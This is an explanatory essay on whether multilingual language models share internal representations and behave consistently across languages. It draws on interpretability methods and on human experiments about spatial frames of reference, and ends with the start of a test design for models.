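# Testing Whether a Multilingual Language Model Has One World Model and Behaves the Same in Every Language

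## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that reads and writes text in many languages. In a stage called pretraining, developers train it on a very large collection of text in these languages, adjusting its internal numbers, the parameters, until it predicts the next word or word fragment well. The model uses the same parameters for every language. Most of the information it can later provide about subjects such as geography or chemistry comes from pretraining.

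English dominates the training mixture largely because it dominates the web. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%. Training data can be even more skewed. English made up 89% of the training text for Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, according to *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025). Developers who try to correct the imbalance only partly succeed. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swiss model trained on 15 trillion word fragments in 1,811 languages, where languages other than English made up about 40% of the data.

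A freshly pretrained network continues whatever text it receives, even a recipe for poison. Developers change that in a second stage, post-training. They give the network example conversations to imitate, then train it to favour replies that raters prefer, including refusals of dangerous requests. Apertus had post-training data in 149 languages, about a twelfth of the number in its pretraining. Data made specifically for safety covers even fewer languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets (78.5%) were in English only, and *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a review of nearly 300 publications that found the language gap in safety research was still growing.

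Developers therefore rely on cross-lingual transfer, in which training in one language also changes the model's behavior in others. Whether this happens depends on how the network stores what it has learned. If English safety training teaches the model to refuse when an internal representation of poisoning is active, and every language activates that representation, the model should also refuse a request in Swahili. It may not refuse if Swahili text activates a different representation. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares English and Swahili, explains that developers have to align each language separately when two languages differ in their internal representations. Correcting the output may be enough if the difference arises only as the network picks its output words.

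### World models and representations

A world model is the internal information about objects, places, facts and their relations that a model uses to answer questions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, make the idea exact with a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera feeds a network, and the network drives the motors. Suppose that activity somewhere in the middle of the network tracks the robot's position on a floor plan, and that a simple function can read the position off that activity. Then the network contains a world model of the room. In symbols,

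φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))),

where w is the state of the real room, α is the camera, f₁ is the first part of the network, g is the simple reading function and φ is the mapping from the room to its floor plan. The word "simple" does a lot of work. A complicated enough g could compute the floor plan by itself, and its success would reveal nothing about the network.

Li and colleagues add a condition before they call a world model learned: no equally simple function may read the floor plan straight from the input. This is harder to satisfy than it looks, because counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough map of some geography. A researcher who finds that map inside a language model may only have found what was in the text. Their definition also concerns the inside of the network and ignores how well it performs. It would be odd to say that a lookup table models tic-tac-toe just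 because it gives every position perfectly.

The formula extends easily to two languages. The room, w, stays the same, but an English description and a Japanese description replace the camera, so there are two versions of α. If a single g reads the floor plan correctly whichever description the model receives, both languages have led to the same internal picture. If each language needs its own g, the picture differs in form or location between the two.

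A representation is a pattern of activity inside the network that carries a piece of information, though philosophers usually require more than that. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient, using a map of Toronto as the example. First, the map carries information about the streets, in the statistical sense that knowing the map reduces uncertainty about them. Second, its owner can use that information, and not just some other property of the map, such as its absorbency. Third, using the information enables navigation that still works when conditions change a little. Fourth, the map plays a causal part in the navigation. The same map also carries information about the ink in stock at the factory that printed it, but it does not represent the ink, because nobody's route depends on that information. Networks likewise carry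 a lot of information that their behavior does not depend on.

A representation is shared if the model uses it for the same content whatever language the input is in, and language-specific if the model uses it for only one language or group of languages.

One of the standard tools researchers use to look for representations is a probe, a simple predictor trained to read some variable from the network's internal activity, such as whether a sentence places a cup to the left or the right of a plate. A successful probe shows that the information is present. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains that this sets only an upper bound on what the network could be using.

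Activation patching replaces some of the network's internal activity in one run with activity from another, for example by copying middle-layer activity from an English run into a Japanese one. If the answer changes accordingly, the copied activity has a causal role, which a probe alone cannot establish.

A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that splits a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features have a recognizable meaning, such as a city or a grammatical gender, so a researcher can check whether the same features are active for the same content in two languages.

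### Four possible answers

Current language models process text in a stack of layers (the larger version of Apertus has 80), and much of the debate is about what happens in the middle layers. One possibility is that all languages share a single model of the world. The early layers would then turn Japanese words into a form that belongs to no language, the middle layers would work on the content, and the late layers would turn the result back into Japanese. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes models that work roughly this way, with language-neutral representations that come before language-specific output.

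The shared model may instead use English as a pivot language, meaning that the network converts other languages into English, does the work there, and converts the result back. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* reports that Llama models asked to translate French into Chinese pass through English, which somewhat lowers the quality of the translation. Models built mainly on Japanese text tend to default to Japanese, which suggests that the proportions of languages in the training data determine the pivot.

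The network might also hold several partly separate world models. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) reports a case that looks like this, in which a language model correctly placed Rashed Al Shashai in Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic but failed on the same question in English and in Swahili. The paper describes such knowledge as stored in language-specific "silos".

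Finally, sharing may vary by language and subject. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) concludes that multilingual representations are "neither fully independent nor fully entangled", giving the example of an English safety filter that partly carries over to Spanish or Portuguese but not cleanly to more distant languages. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) summarises earlier work as finding that models mostly store knowledge independently of language, with widespread exceptions among less common facts.

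Two experiments can distinguish these possibilities. In the first, researchers ask the model a question in Japanese and read a provisional answer at every layer using the logit lens, which converts a layer's activity into the word the network would produce if it stopped there. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to prompts such as "The main religion in Thailand is". In the second, researchers edit a fact by changing the model's parameters so that it gives a new, false answer in English, then ask the same question in the other languages.

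| Possible answer | Reading a Japanese question layer by layer | Editing the fact in English only |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model, translation at the edges | No language leads in the middle; Japanese emerges at the end | The answer changes in every language |
| A shared model that runs through English | The English answer leads in the middle, then the Japanese one overtakes it | The answer changes in every language |
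| Several partly separate models | Japanese leads throughout | Other languages keep the old answer |
| Sharing that varies | The pattern depends on the subject and the language | The answer changes for some facts and languages only |

Neither experiment is conclusive. The logit lens can only show a representation as words. In a network trained mostly on English, a language-neutral representation may happen to lie closest to English words, and so look like a pivot when it isn't one. A sharper test uses a distinction that English lacks, such as the one French and Chinese both make between a familiar and a polite "you". When the network translates French into Chinese, this distinction should tend to get lost if the network converts the French into English along the way, but should survive if the middle layers are language-neutral.

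When an edit made in English also changes the model's answer in Hindi, that is good evidence that the two languages share something. When it doesn't, the editing method may be at fault. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) notes that the layer where these methods write a fact is not necessarily where the network stores it. Verma and colleagues edited facts in English in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, and counted an edit as successful when the new answer became more probable than the original. On one dataset, the most effective of their three methods succeeded in 97% of cases in English and 90% in German, but only 54% to 59% in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. Allowing for the limits of the editing methods, these results fit neither a single store of facts that all languages can use equally nor a fully separate store for each language.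 In a starker example from *CLM-Bench* (2026), researchers edited one fact to different values in Chinese and in English, and the model then gave different answers in the two languages.

### Same representations and same behaviour

Asking a model the same question in several languages and comparing the answers measures behavioural consistency, meaning whether the model does the same thing in each language. It doesn't measure representational consistency, which is whether the model uses the same internal information to do it. *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues, 2024) measures both. For behaviour, it takes the facts that a model answers correctly in one language and computes the share it also answers correctly in a second. For representation, it takes the false answers that were successfully planted in the first language and computes the share that also appears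 in the second. The two results can differ. Among Chinese, Japanese, Hebrew and Arabic, most of the models tested gave consistent answers fairly often, but false answers planted in one of these languages seldom appeared in another.

Lu and colleagues show how a model can have the right fact available and still answer differently in two languages. They tested Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on 2,862 hand-checked facts covering six languages. The model answered 21.3% of all the examples correctly. When it answered a Japanese prompt correctly, the English answer typically ranked first from around layer 21, and the Japanese word replaced it in the last layers. In 78.3% of the failures, the correct English answer never ranked first. In the other 21.7%, about one question in six overall, the model reached the correct answer in English and then produced a wrong one in the language of the question.

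Missing vocabulary doesn't fully explain these failures, because the model translated 56.1% of the same answers correctly when Lu and colleagues asked it to. They then computed the average difference between the network's activity during translation and its activity during factual questions, and added that difference at layer 21. Across languages, the share of correct intermediate answers that became correct final answers rose from about 40% to about 68%. The intervention did not supply the missing fact, so in these cases the languages shared the fact, and behaviour differed because the last step failed. This makes the case of Rashed Al Shashai look less decisive, since a wrong answer in English does not by itself show that the model can't access the fact in English.

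In the opposite case, a model reaches the same answer in different languages by different internal routes. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, studied questions that require two steps, such as naming the capital of Rod Laver's country of nationality. The model has to get from Laver to Australia, then from Australia to Canberra. They asked such questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, and kept only those for which the model could already give each fact separately. They then searched for the attention heads that carry the intermediate result, Australia, to the final answer. Attention heads are components that move information from one position in the text to another.

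Kim and colleagues found one set of attention heads that all five languages used, and further sets particular to individual languages. Disabling the shared set lowered the log-probability of the correct answer 39 to 89 times as much as disabling the same number of random heads. The sets particular to Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish hardly overlapped. Their average Jaccard index, which is the number of heads two sets share divided by the number in either, was 0.017 in Llama 3.1 70B and 0.057 in Qwen 2.5 72B. Some of this separation is built into the method, because the researchers removed the heads common to all five languages before they identified the language-particular ones. Korean and Spanish could still have shared heads that English did not use, but in Llama they shared none. A model may therefore answer "Canberra" correctly in two languages while using partly different heads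 in each.

Many models now write out intermediate reasoning steps before they answer. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) separates outcome consistency, where translated prompts lead to the same final answer, from trace consistency, where the visible steps match in content and order. The visible steps are output, so trace consistency is also a property of the model's behaviour. When a model writes out its steps, a single exchange can involve three languages: the input language of the request, the reasoning language of the steps and the output language of the answer. A difference that seems to come from the input language may therefore come from the reasoning language.

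Not every difference in behaviour between languages is a fault. Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI*, draw on surveys of ordinary English and Japanese speakers about what counts as knowing how to do something. When asked whether a person who has studied skiing from textbooks and videos but has never skied knows how to ski, 68% of Japanese speakers and 19% of English speakers said yes. When asked about a person who gains the ability to sing well by artificial means, without training, 17% of Japanese speakers and 79% of English speakers said the person knows how. Mizumoto and colleagues argue that the English and Japanese expressions express different concepts, even though each is the normal translation of the other. If they are right, a model that gives the same answer in both languages in such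 cases is wrong in one of them.

### Language, thought and space

Linguistic relativity, the idea that differences between languages produce differences in thinking, is much older than language models. Researchers also call such effects "Whorfian", after the American linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf. The strong form holds that language limits thought, so people cannot form, or cannot reason with, a concept that their language cannot express. The weak form holds only that language biases habitual thought. On this view, speakers of different languages notice, remember and group things differently by default, but can do otherwise when a task requires it.

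Majid, Bowerman and colleagues (2004), in *Can language restructure cognition?*, argue that ordinary mechanisms are enough to explain such effects. Experience with a language directs attention, much as exposure to speech leaves infants less sensitive to sound contrasts that their own language does not use. People also put what they see into words to remember it. And when a language uses one word for several situations, its speakers are prompted to look for what those situations have in common. Sceptics reply, as Mizumoto and colleagues report, that the measured differences are differences in style or attention, and that rational thought itself is the same everywhere. The weak thesis is compatible with the first of these claims.

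The analogy with a language model needs some care, because a person has one or a few native languages, learned alongside a life in a particular place, while a multilingual model has one set of parameters for all its languages and only the language of the prompt varies. The nearest human parallel is a bilingual who switches languages, and Majid and colleagues list the effects of bilingualism among their open questions. Still, researchers can test a counterpart of each form of the thesis. If prompt language merely biases a model, a plain instruction to describe a scene in a different way should override the bias. If prompt language limits the model, it should fail to follow that instruction, even though it follows it well in another language.

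Space is a good subject for this test because languages differ sharply in how they describe the same scene. A frame of reference is the coordinate system a speaker uses to say where one object is with respect to another. Majid and colleagues explain the main kinds with a fork and a spoon on a table. In the relative frame, speakers use the viewer's own left and right, so a fork to the left of the spoon is to its right once the viewer walks round to the far side. In the absolute frame, they use fixed bearings, so a fork north of the spoon is north of it from every side of the table. In the intrinsic frame, they use the parts of the reference object, and speakers of Mopan, in Belize, can say that the fork is at the spoon's "nose".

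English speakers use the relative and intrinsic frames for objects on a table and keep north and south for geography. Speakers of Guugu Yimithirr, in Australia, use the absolute frame even for the body, as in "There's an ant on your south leg". To talk this way, a person must always know where north is, even indoors, and must remember the compass directions in a scene. Turning around changes what is on a person's left but not what is to the north, so psychologists can find out which frame people use in memory by turning them from one table to face another.

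People, like networks, can produce the same output by different methods. Majid and colleagues describe Japanese speakers who, when giving route directions, sometimes point in the geographically correct direction, as if they used an absolute frame of reference. Their glances and shoulder turns just before pointing indicate that they work out the direction from remembered left and right turns. Speakers of absolute languages point without these movements.

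Languages that use the relative frame also differ in how they assign directions to an object that, unlike a car, has no front of its own. If a viewer looks at a blue ball with a red ball near it, the blue ball's front, back, left and right have to come from the viewer's own. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes three conventions for projecting them. Hausa, spoken mainly in Nigeria and Niger, uses a translated projection, in which the viewer's axes move onto the blue ball unchanged, so its front is the side pointing away from the viewer. Tamil uses a rotated projection, in which the axes turn through 180 degrees, as if the ball were a person facing the viewer, so front and back change places and so do left and right. English uses a reflected projection, which reverses only front and back.

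| Convention | Red ball between viewer and blue ball | Red ball beyond the blue ball | Red ball on the viewer's left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated (Hausa) | behind the blue ball | in front of it | to its left |
| Rotated (Tamil) | in front of the blue ball | behind it | to its right |
| Reflected (English) | in front of the blue ball | behind it | to its left |

Under these conventions, the English sentence "the red ball is in front of the blue ball" and its word-for-word Hausa translation place the red ball on opposite sides of the blue one. A model that applied the English convention to Hausa would give the same answer in both languages, and its Hausa answer would be wrong.

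## What experiments with human speakers found about language and space

People's descriptions of a scene don't show how they remember it, so Brown and Levinson (1993), in *Linguistic and Non Linguistic Coding of Spatial Arrays*, tested memory with tasks that required no speaking. They compared Dutch speakers in the Netherlands with speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language, in Tenejapa in southern Mexico.

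Tzeltal speakers in Tenejapa use the slope of their land like compass directions to describe where things are. The land falls more than 2,000 metres from south to north over about thirty kilometres. They call south "uphill" and north "downhill", and use one term, "across", for both east and west. They can say that a cup on a table is downhill of a bottle, but their language has no ordinary way to say that the cup is to the left of the bottle from where the speaker stands.

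### Turning people round

In the animals-in-a-row task, the participant faces east at a table where the experimenter has lined up three toy animals, all heading the same way, for example to the participant's left, which is north. The participant studies them without a time limit. The experimenter then removes them, waits 30 seconds, and leads the participant to a second table about six metres away, where the participant faces west. The experimenter returns the animals and says, "Make it again, just the same". A participant who remembered the animals heading left will point them left, which is now south, while one who remembered them heading downhill (north) will point them north, which is now to the right.

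Brown and Levinson tried to keep language out of the task. Their instructions contained no direction words, and they asked for descriptions only after all the memory tasks. During practice they corrected the order of the animals so that participants would focus on order rather than direction. The delay made participants less likely to rely on a lingering visual image or a silently repeated phrase.

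Each participant did five trials and was classified as absolute or relative if at least four answers were of that type. In a second task, the experimenter walked a toy man along a path of two or three straight sections joined at right angles. The participant then had to find the same path in a printed maze on the other table.

| Task | Participants | Absolute | Relative | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
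| Animals in a row | 27 Tzeltal speakers | 20 | 2 | 5 |
| Animals in a row | 37 Dutch speakers | 0 | 35 | 2 |
| Maze | 25 Tzeltal speakers | 18 | 4 | 3 |
| Maze | 39 Dutch speakers | 0 | 38 | 1 |

The difference between Dutch and Tzeltal speakers is very large, although excluding some participants made the Dutch results look slightly more consistent. Brown and Levinson left out one Dutch participant who had trouble telling left from right and gave many absolute answers, and, in the animals task, two who always faced the animals the same way. The Tzeltal speakers were less consistent. They got the order of the animals wrong in 31% of trials, against 3% for the Dutch, which Brown and Levinson attributed partly to the strangeness of the situation. Brown and Levinson also found that Tzeltal speakers often treated a shape and its left-right mirror image as the same. When 27 Tzeltal speakers judged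 whether a part matched a figure, they accepted over 60% of the mirror-image parts.

The animals always stood in a line from left to right. The chips task, as Majid and colleagues describe it, adds the front-back direction. The participant sees a card with a large dot and a small dot. The small dot is on the near side, the far side, the left or the right. After waiting 30 seconds and turning 180 degrees, the participant picks the matching card from four. If the small dot was on the far side, the relative answer is the card with it still on the far side, and the absolute answer is the card with it on the near side. Dutch speakers gave overwhelmingly relative answers and Tzeltal speakers overwhelmingly absolute ones. Over 80% of the Tzeltal speakers gave absolute answers in at least six of the eight trials.

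Another of these tasks requires an inference. The participant sees a cone and a cube on the first table, then a cube and a cylinder on the second, and finally returns to the first table to place the cylinder next to the cone. Dutch speakers again used a relative frame of reference and Tzeltal speakers an absolute one. Participants never saw the cone and the cylinder together, so they could not have answered by remembering a picture of the scene.

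Majid and colleagues report the same match between speech and memory across ten communities. Speakers of Guugu Yimithirr and Arrernte in Australia, Hai//om in Namibia, Tzeltal in Mexico, Longgu in the Solomon Islands, Belhare in Nepal and Balinese in Indonesia gave absolute answers. Speakers of Dutch, Japanese and Yukatek, which like Tzeltal is a Mayan language of Mexico, gave relative answers.

But all seven absolute communities are rural, while the Dutch and Japanese speakers live in cities in industrial countries. Majid and colleagues reply that the Yukatek speakers are rural too, and that within communities literacy is not associated with a preference for either frame, except among Belhare speakers. The Yukatek case is therefore important, but the evidence from it is less clear than it looks. Brown and Levinson mention a Yucatec group in which 10 of 16 people gave neither a relative nor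 an absolute answer, but set the animals facing the same way every time, whatever they had seen.

### Changing the surroundings and keeping the language

Brown and Levinson had tested the Dutch speakers in a laboratory and the Tzeltal speakers on the veranda of a house in their own hills, so the two groups differed in surroundings as well as language. In *Turning the tables*, Li and Gleitman (2002) kept the language constant and changed only the surroundings. Their participants were students at the University of Pennsylvania who spoke only English. When eight of them described pictures to each other in pairs, 82% of the descriptions were relative, 18% were intrinsic and none were absolute.

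Forty other students then did the animals task. Ten worked in a bare room with the window blinds down, ten in the same room with the blinds up and the university library in view, and 20 on a lawn surrounded by campus buildings. With the blinds down, the students behaved like the Dutch speakers. With the blinds up or outdoors, about half gave relative answers and half gave absolute ones, and each person usually stuck to one kind. The outdoor group's difference from the blinds-down group was statistically significant (p = 0.035), and the blinds-up group's was just short of significant (p = 0.056).

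In another experiment, Li and Gleitman put a toy, a pair of ducks on a paper pond, on each table and never mentioned it. For 20 students, the ducks were on the student's right at both tables, and these students answered like the Dutch speakers. For another 20, the ducks were at the south end of both tables, so they changed sides when the student turned round, and these students answered like the Tzeltal speakers. When ten students simply walked round to the opposite side of a single table, nine also answered like the Tzeltal speakers, rebuilding the row in its original compass direction.

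Li and Gleitman attribute these results to the instruction "Make it the same," which does not specify in what respect. When landmarks were visible, 70% of the students asked which way was meant, compared with 20% in the room with the blinds down. The experimenter never told them, so they had to guess. Li and Gleitman suggest that people base this guess on how their community talks. English speakers usually describe the position of something on a table using left and right, while Tzeltal speakers usually use uphill and downhill. On this account, habits of speech influence how people understand a vague request, but their spatial reasoning is the same everywhere.

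Li and Gleitman also point to evidence from creatures without language. Rats in a maze go back to the same place if there are enough cues around them, and otherwise repeat the turn they have learned. After a researcher turned nine-month-old infants around, the infants expected an interesting event on the same side of their body in a laboratory, but in the same place in the room at home.

Li and Gleitman suspect that the communities differ because of schooling, or how closely people live together. Comparing two Tamil-speaking communities in India might have separated these effects from that of language, because one prefers relative terms and the other prefers absolute ones. The animals task showed no reliable difference between the two. A substitute task did, but the community that preferred relative terms was also more urban, so the comparison still could not separate the effect of language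 from those of schooling or living close together.

### The reply from Levinson's group

Levinson, Kita and colleagues (2002), in *Returning the tables*, argue that Li and Gleitman misread their own results because they failed to distinguish the intrinsic frame of reference from the absolute one. A student who points the animals towards the ducks may be remembering "facing the ducks", an intrinsic description that is ordinary in English. When the ducks are at the south end of both tables, this gives the same answer as the absolute description "facing south".

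Levinson and colleagues separated the intrinsic and absolute explanations by turning ten Dutch participants through 90 degrees instead of 180. Participants now had to line the animals up towards or away from themselves to preserve the original compass direction, and along the table to keep them facing the ducks. On average, they kept the animals facing the ducks in 3.7 of five trials. This fits the intrinsic explanation well, but the sample was small and the majority was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). It became significant when the researchers added the participants who had turned through 180 degrees, but that doesn't help much, since the intrinsic and absolute answers are the same after a 180-degree turn.

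A second experiment tested a slightly harder version of the memory task. Ten Dutch participants got back only the three animals they had seen, as in Li and Gleitman's version, and followed the ducks in 3.8 of five trials on average. Another ten had to pick the three out of four, and they followed the ducks only once in five trials and otherwise went back to left and right. Levinson and colleagues conclude that Dutch speakers habitually use the relative frame and that the ducks can displace it only when the task is easy.

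Levinson and colleagues could not reproduce Li and Gleitman's outdoor result. They tested 20 Dutch students on the Nijmegen campus, between a tower block, a library, a café and a canteen. The students gave an average of 0.60 absolute answers out of five, compared with 0.55 for an earlier group indoors. Levinson and colleagues suspect that participants in Li and Gleitman's version, who had only three animals to remember, noticed that the test was about direction and tried to work out what the experimenter wanted, which would explain why so many of them asked.

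This is plausible, but the objection also applies to the original study. Levinson and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the Tzeltal speakers were also given back only the three animals they had seen. They also fault Li and Gleitman for leaving out the delay, although Li and Gleitman report a 30-second delay. The Tzeltal result has further support from the maze and the cone and cylinder problem, where direction is much less conspicuous and Tzeltal speakers still gave absolute answers.

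Landmarks don't explain the whole pattern either. The Arrernte speakers still gave absolute answers when researchers tested them in a room without windows. Levinson and colleagues describe two Tenejapans in an unfamiliar city at night, where no landmark from home could have helped them. One asked the other whether the hot tap on a sink was the uphill or the downhill one.

Levinson and colleagues' argument that language is the cause rests mainly on what speakers must remember to describe a scene later. Someone who remembers only that a glass stood to the left of a bottle can't work out later whether it stood to the north, unless they also remember which way they were facing. Speakers of a language without a relative frame must therefore note fixed directions in anything they may later want to describe. This is a good reason to expect absolute information in their memory, but not to expect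 relative information to be missing. Levinson and colleagues also accept that showing a causal link would take further work.

### What people can do and what they prefer

The rotation tasks allow two right answers, so they measure preference. In *Spatial reasoning in Tenejapan Mayans*, Li, Abarbanell and colleagues (2011) tested ability instead, using tasks with only one right answer and giving feedback after each trial. *Framing Whorf*, Bohnemeyer and Levinson's reply to that study, describes the first experiment. Tzeltal speakers memorised a card with two coloured dots and carried it in a closed box to a second table, turning 180 degrees on the way. They then chose the card that lay in the same direction as the one in the box. In one condition they let the box turn with them, so the dots kept their position relative to the body. In the other they kept the box aligned with the room while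 they turned.

The participants who turned the box with them did slightly better. In a second experiment, participants had to remember paths of one, two or three sections. Longer paths hurt performance more when the answer depended on the room than when it depended on their own bodies. So speakers of an absolute language can solve spatial problems from the position of their own bodies, and sometimes find this easier than using the room.

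Bohnemeyer and Levinson accept this but deny that it shows a relative frame. A participant holding the box could remember that the yellow dot was near the left hand. That locates the dot by a part of the body, and Tzeltal has words for describing position this way. None of the tasks required a relative description, such as "the ball is left of the tree". The two conditions were also unequal, because people can feel where their hands are but have to keep track of a room as they turn.

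They think a better test is whether people can tell a shape from its mirror image. In an earlier study by Levinson and Brown, Dutch speakers did this reliably, but only one of 16 Tzeltal speakers learned to. Thirteen still accepted mirror images after explicit instruction and training.

According to Bohnemeyer and Levinson, Daniel Haun (a co-author of the 2002 reply) and colleagues reported in 2011 that they had tried and failed to teach people in two cultures to use each other's spatial system. Haun's team also compared memory for three objects with memory for eight among Hai//om speakers in Namibia and Dutch speakers in the Netherlands. With eight objects, the Hai//om speakers almost always gave absolute answers. Li, Abarbanell and colleagues, by contrast, had found that harder problems favoured body-based answers.

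Bohnemeyer and Levinson suggest that the two lines of research may be compatible, since one studies what people do by default and the other studies what they can learn. That can't fully explain the conflicting results, because trying to train people also tests their ability. The differences between the tasks probably matter more. Tzeltal speakers succeeded when they could use their own body as the reference point, and failed when they had to distinguish left from right in a shape in front of them. It is still unclear how far they could learn a relative frame for ordinary objects, and the evidence that they can't comes from Levinson's side of the dispute.

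The two sides also disagree about whether people would puzzle over the instruction "make it the same". Bohnemeyer and Levinson write that a person asked to set up a desk the same way against the opposite wall would hardly ask whether that meant left to right or north to south. But most of Li and Gleitman's students did ask a question of this kind once they could see landmarks. Bohnemeyer and Levinson's stronger argument is that people act on the first interpretation that comes to mind. If one interpretation comes to mind first in Nijmegen and another in Tenejapa, that difference is worth explaining, whether or not it counts as a difference in reasoning.

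### Two frames in one action

The Tsimane', an Indigenous people of farmers and foragers in the Bolivian Amazon, don't fit either of the labels, relative or absolute, that both sides had mostly applied to whole communities. Pitt, Carstensen and colleagues (2022), in *Different reference frames on different axes*, found that Tsimane' adults preferred environment-based frames for left-right positions and body-based frames for front-back positions, both in speech and in memory.

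In *One Action, Two Reference Frames*, Pitt (2025) tested whether people combine body-based and room-based reference frames at the same moment. The participant faces a table with a group of four cups at each corner and one cup in the centre, takes an object from one of the cups, turns 180 degrees and puts it in the "same" cup on an identical table. The centre cup is only for practice, which leaves 16 trials. If the object was in the far left cup, someone relying only on the body chooses the far left cup again, and someone relying only on the room chooses the near right one. A person who chooses the far right cup has used the body for distance and the room for side.

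Forty-two Tsimane' adults and 68 students in California took part. Pitt scored each placement twice, once for the group of cups and once for the cup within the group, and pooled the scores.

| Left-right position | Front-back position | Tsimane' adults | US students |
|---|---|---|---|
| by the room | by the body | 48% | 25% |
| by the body | by the body | 19% | 58% |
| by the room | by the room | 22% | 16% |
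| by the body | by the room | 11% | 1% |

Most Tsimane' responses (59%) mixed two frames of reference in a single movement, as did about a quarter of the American ones. Pitt attributes this to the difficulty of telling left from right, which children show when they confuse b with d. People therefore fall back on something easier, such as the door side and the window side of a room. Front and back are easier to tell apart. Reading gives people practice with left and right, which may be why schooled adults rely on their bodies more.

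The Tsimane' went by the room for left and right in 70% of responses and by the body for front and back in 67%. Confusion alone would not produce these figures, because people who forgot which side the object had been on would match the room only half the time. The choices on the two axes also look nearly independent. If they were fully independent, 47% of responses (70% × 67%) would combine the two, and 48% did.

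Pitt takes the mixing as evidence against the idea that language is the main influence on spatial memory, since a speaker describes a given spatial relation in one frame at a time. This conclusion seems premature, because the Tsimane' in the 2022 study used different frames on different axes in speech as well as in memory, so language and memory still matched. The Tsimane' results do undermine the practice of giving each community a single preferred frame. Pitt points out that researchers have based such classifications largely on rows of objects running from left to right, like the animals. Pitt and colleagues suggest that the ease of telling directions apart may shape both how people speak and what they remember.

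### Bilinguals tested in each language

Comparisons between communities involve people whose lives differ, a problem that testing bilinguals in each of their languages largely avoids. Cheng and Wu (2024), in *Spatialization of time in bilinguals*, found only two studies of how the language of testing affects the way bilinguals lay out time in space. This is a separate question from which frames of reference people use for objects.

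In one experiment, the experimenter marked a point in front of a Mandarin-English bilingual's chest as "today", for example, and the participant pointed to where "yesterday" or "tomorrow" belonged. Participants used the vertical direction more often when tested in Mandarin, which has more up-and-down expressions for time than English. In the other experiment, Arabic-English bilinguals arranged pictures of a story in order on a table, and were more likely to arrange them from right to left when tested in Arabic.

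These are real effects of the testing language, but Cheng and Wu attribute the Arabic one to the direction of Arabic writing, not to the language itself. They cite an experiment that makes this more credible. Chinese speakers from Taiwan, who are used to text in both directions, read Chinese printed either vertically or horizontally before a task about the order of events. The speakers showed a vertical bias only after the vertical text. Cheng and Wu add that both bilingual studies openly asked people to arrange time in space, so participants may have guessed the purpose. Nobody had yet checked whether the effect still appears in a task that hides it.

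The evidence about objects is more limited. Brown and Levinson tried to exclude younger men because many of them knew some Spanish, which would have made the results hard to interpret. Bohnemeyer and Levinson mention later work that found some relative language among bilinguals in the town of Tenejapa and almost none in other Tzeltal-speaking communities. Either Spanish or town life could explain that difference.

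### Lessons for any test

The animals task can show which frame people prefer, but only a task with one right answer can show whether they can use another. The experiment with the box shows how easily such a task goes wrong, so before concluding that someone used a relative frame, a researcher has to check that no other frame would have given the same answer.

"The same" is an ambiguous instruction, and no rewording makes it neutral, because naming a frame of reference tells participants which one to use. Researchers can test direction indirectly through another task, as the maze does, and they can record how often participants ask what is meant. They can also give explicit instructions to a separate group. If the difference between speakers of two languages disappears in that group, it came from how people interpreted the request.

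Surroundings can produce differences that look like effects of language. A window, a toy or a walk round the table was enough to make English speakers answer like Tzeltal speakers. The surroundings therefore have to be identical in every language tested, and varying them within one language is a useful way to measure how large a difference they can produce by themselves. After a 180-degree turn, "facing the ducks" and "facing south" can lead to the same answer, so a test that uses only this angle can't always distinguish an intrinsic answer from an absolute one.

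A correlation between spatial language and spatial memory, even across ten communities, does not establish the cause. Language may shape memory, a way of life may shape both, or both may depend on how easily people tell left from right. Assigning the test language at random would rule out differences between the people tested as an explanation, but it would not separate the effect of a language from the effects of its script and reading habits, as the Arabic result shows.

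Labeling each language with a single frame of reference is too coarse. The two Tamil-speaking communities prefer different terms, and a Tsimane' adult can use a different frame on each axis when placing a single object in a cup. Results should therefore be reported separately for each axis and task, along with the spread between individuals. Averages can be especially misleading. Li and Gleitman's outdoor group gave absolute answers about half the time, but nearly every student was consistent, with some almost always going by compass direction and others by left and right.

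## How to design a spatial test for a language model

The rotation task works with a language model, but it measures something slightly different than it does in people. A person has to remember the row of animals, while a model still has the description in its input when it answers. The model's answer therefore shows how it interprets "the same" rather than what it remembers. To find out whether the model has worked out more about the scene than the text states, researchers have to examine its internal activity.

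The test has a behavioural part, which works on any model that accepts text, and an internal part, which needs an open model whose activity researchers can read and change.

### Choosing languages and writing the items

Ideally, the model is fluent in the test language, and researchers have documented how its speakers describe and remember space. Few languages meet both conditions. Tzeltal and Guugu Yimithirr have well-documented absolute frames of reference but very little text online. Models are good at Dutch and Japanese, but speakers of both gave relative answers, as English speakers usually do. Tamil is a reasonable compromise because it has far more text than Tzeltal or Guugu Yimithirr, some of its speakers prefer absolute terms, and its projection convention differs from the English one. Including Hausa adds a third projection convention. Japanese is a useful control because its grammar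 and script differ from those of English, but its speakers also favour the relative frame. If Japanese shifts the model's answers as much as Tamil does, the frame of reference is probably not the reason for the shift.

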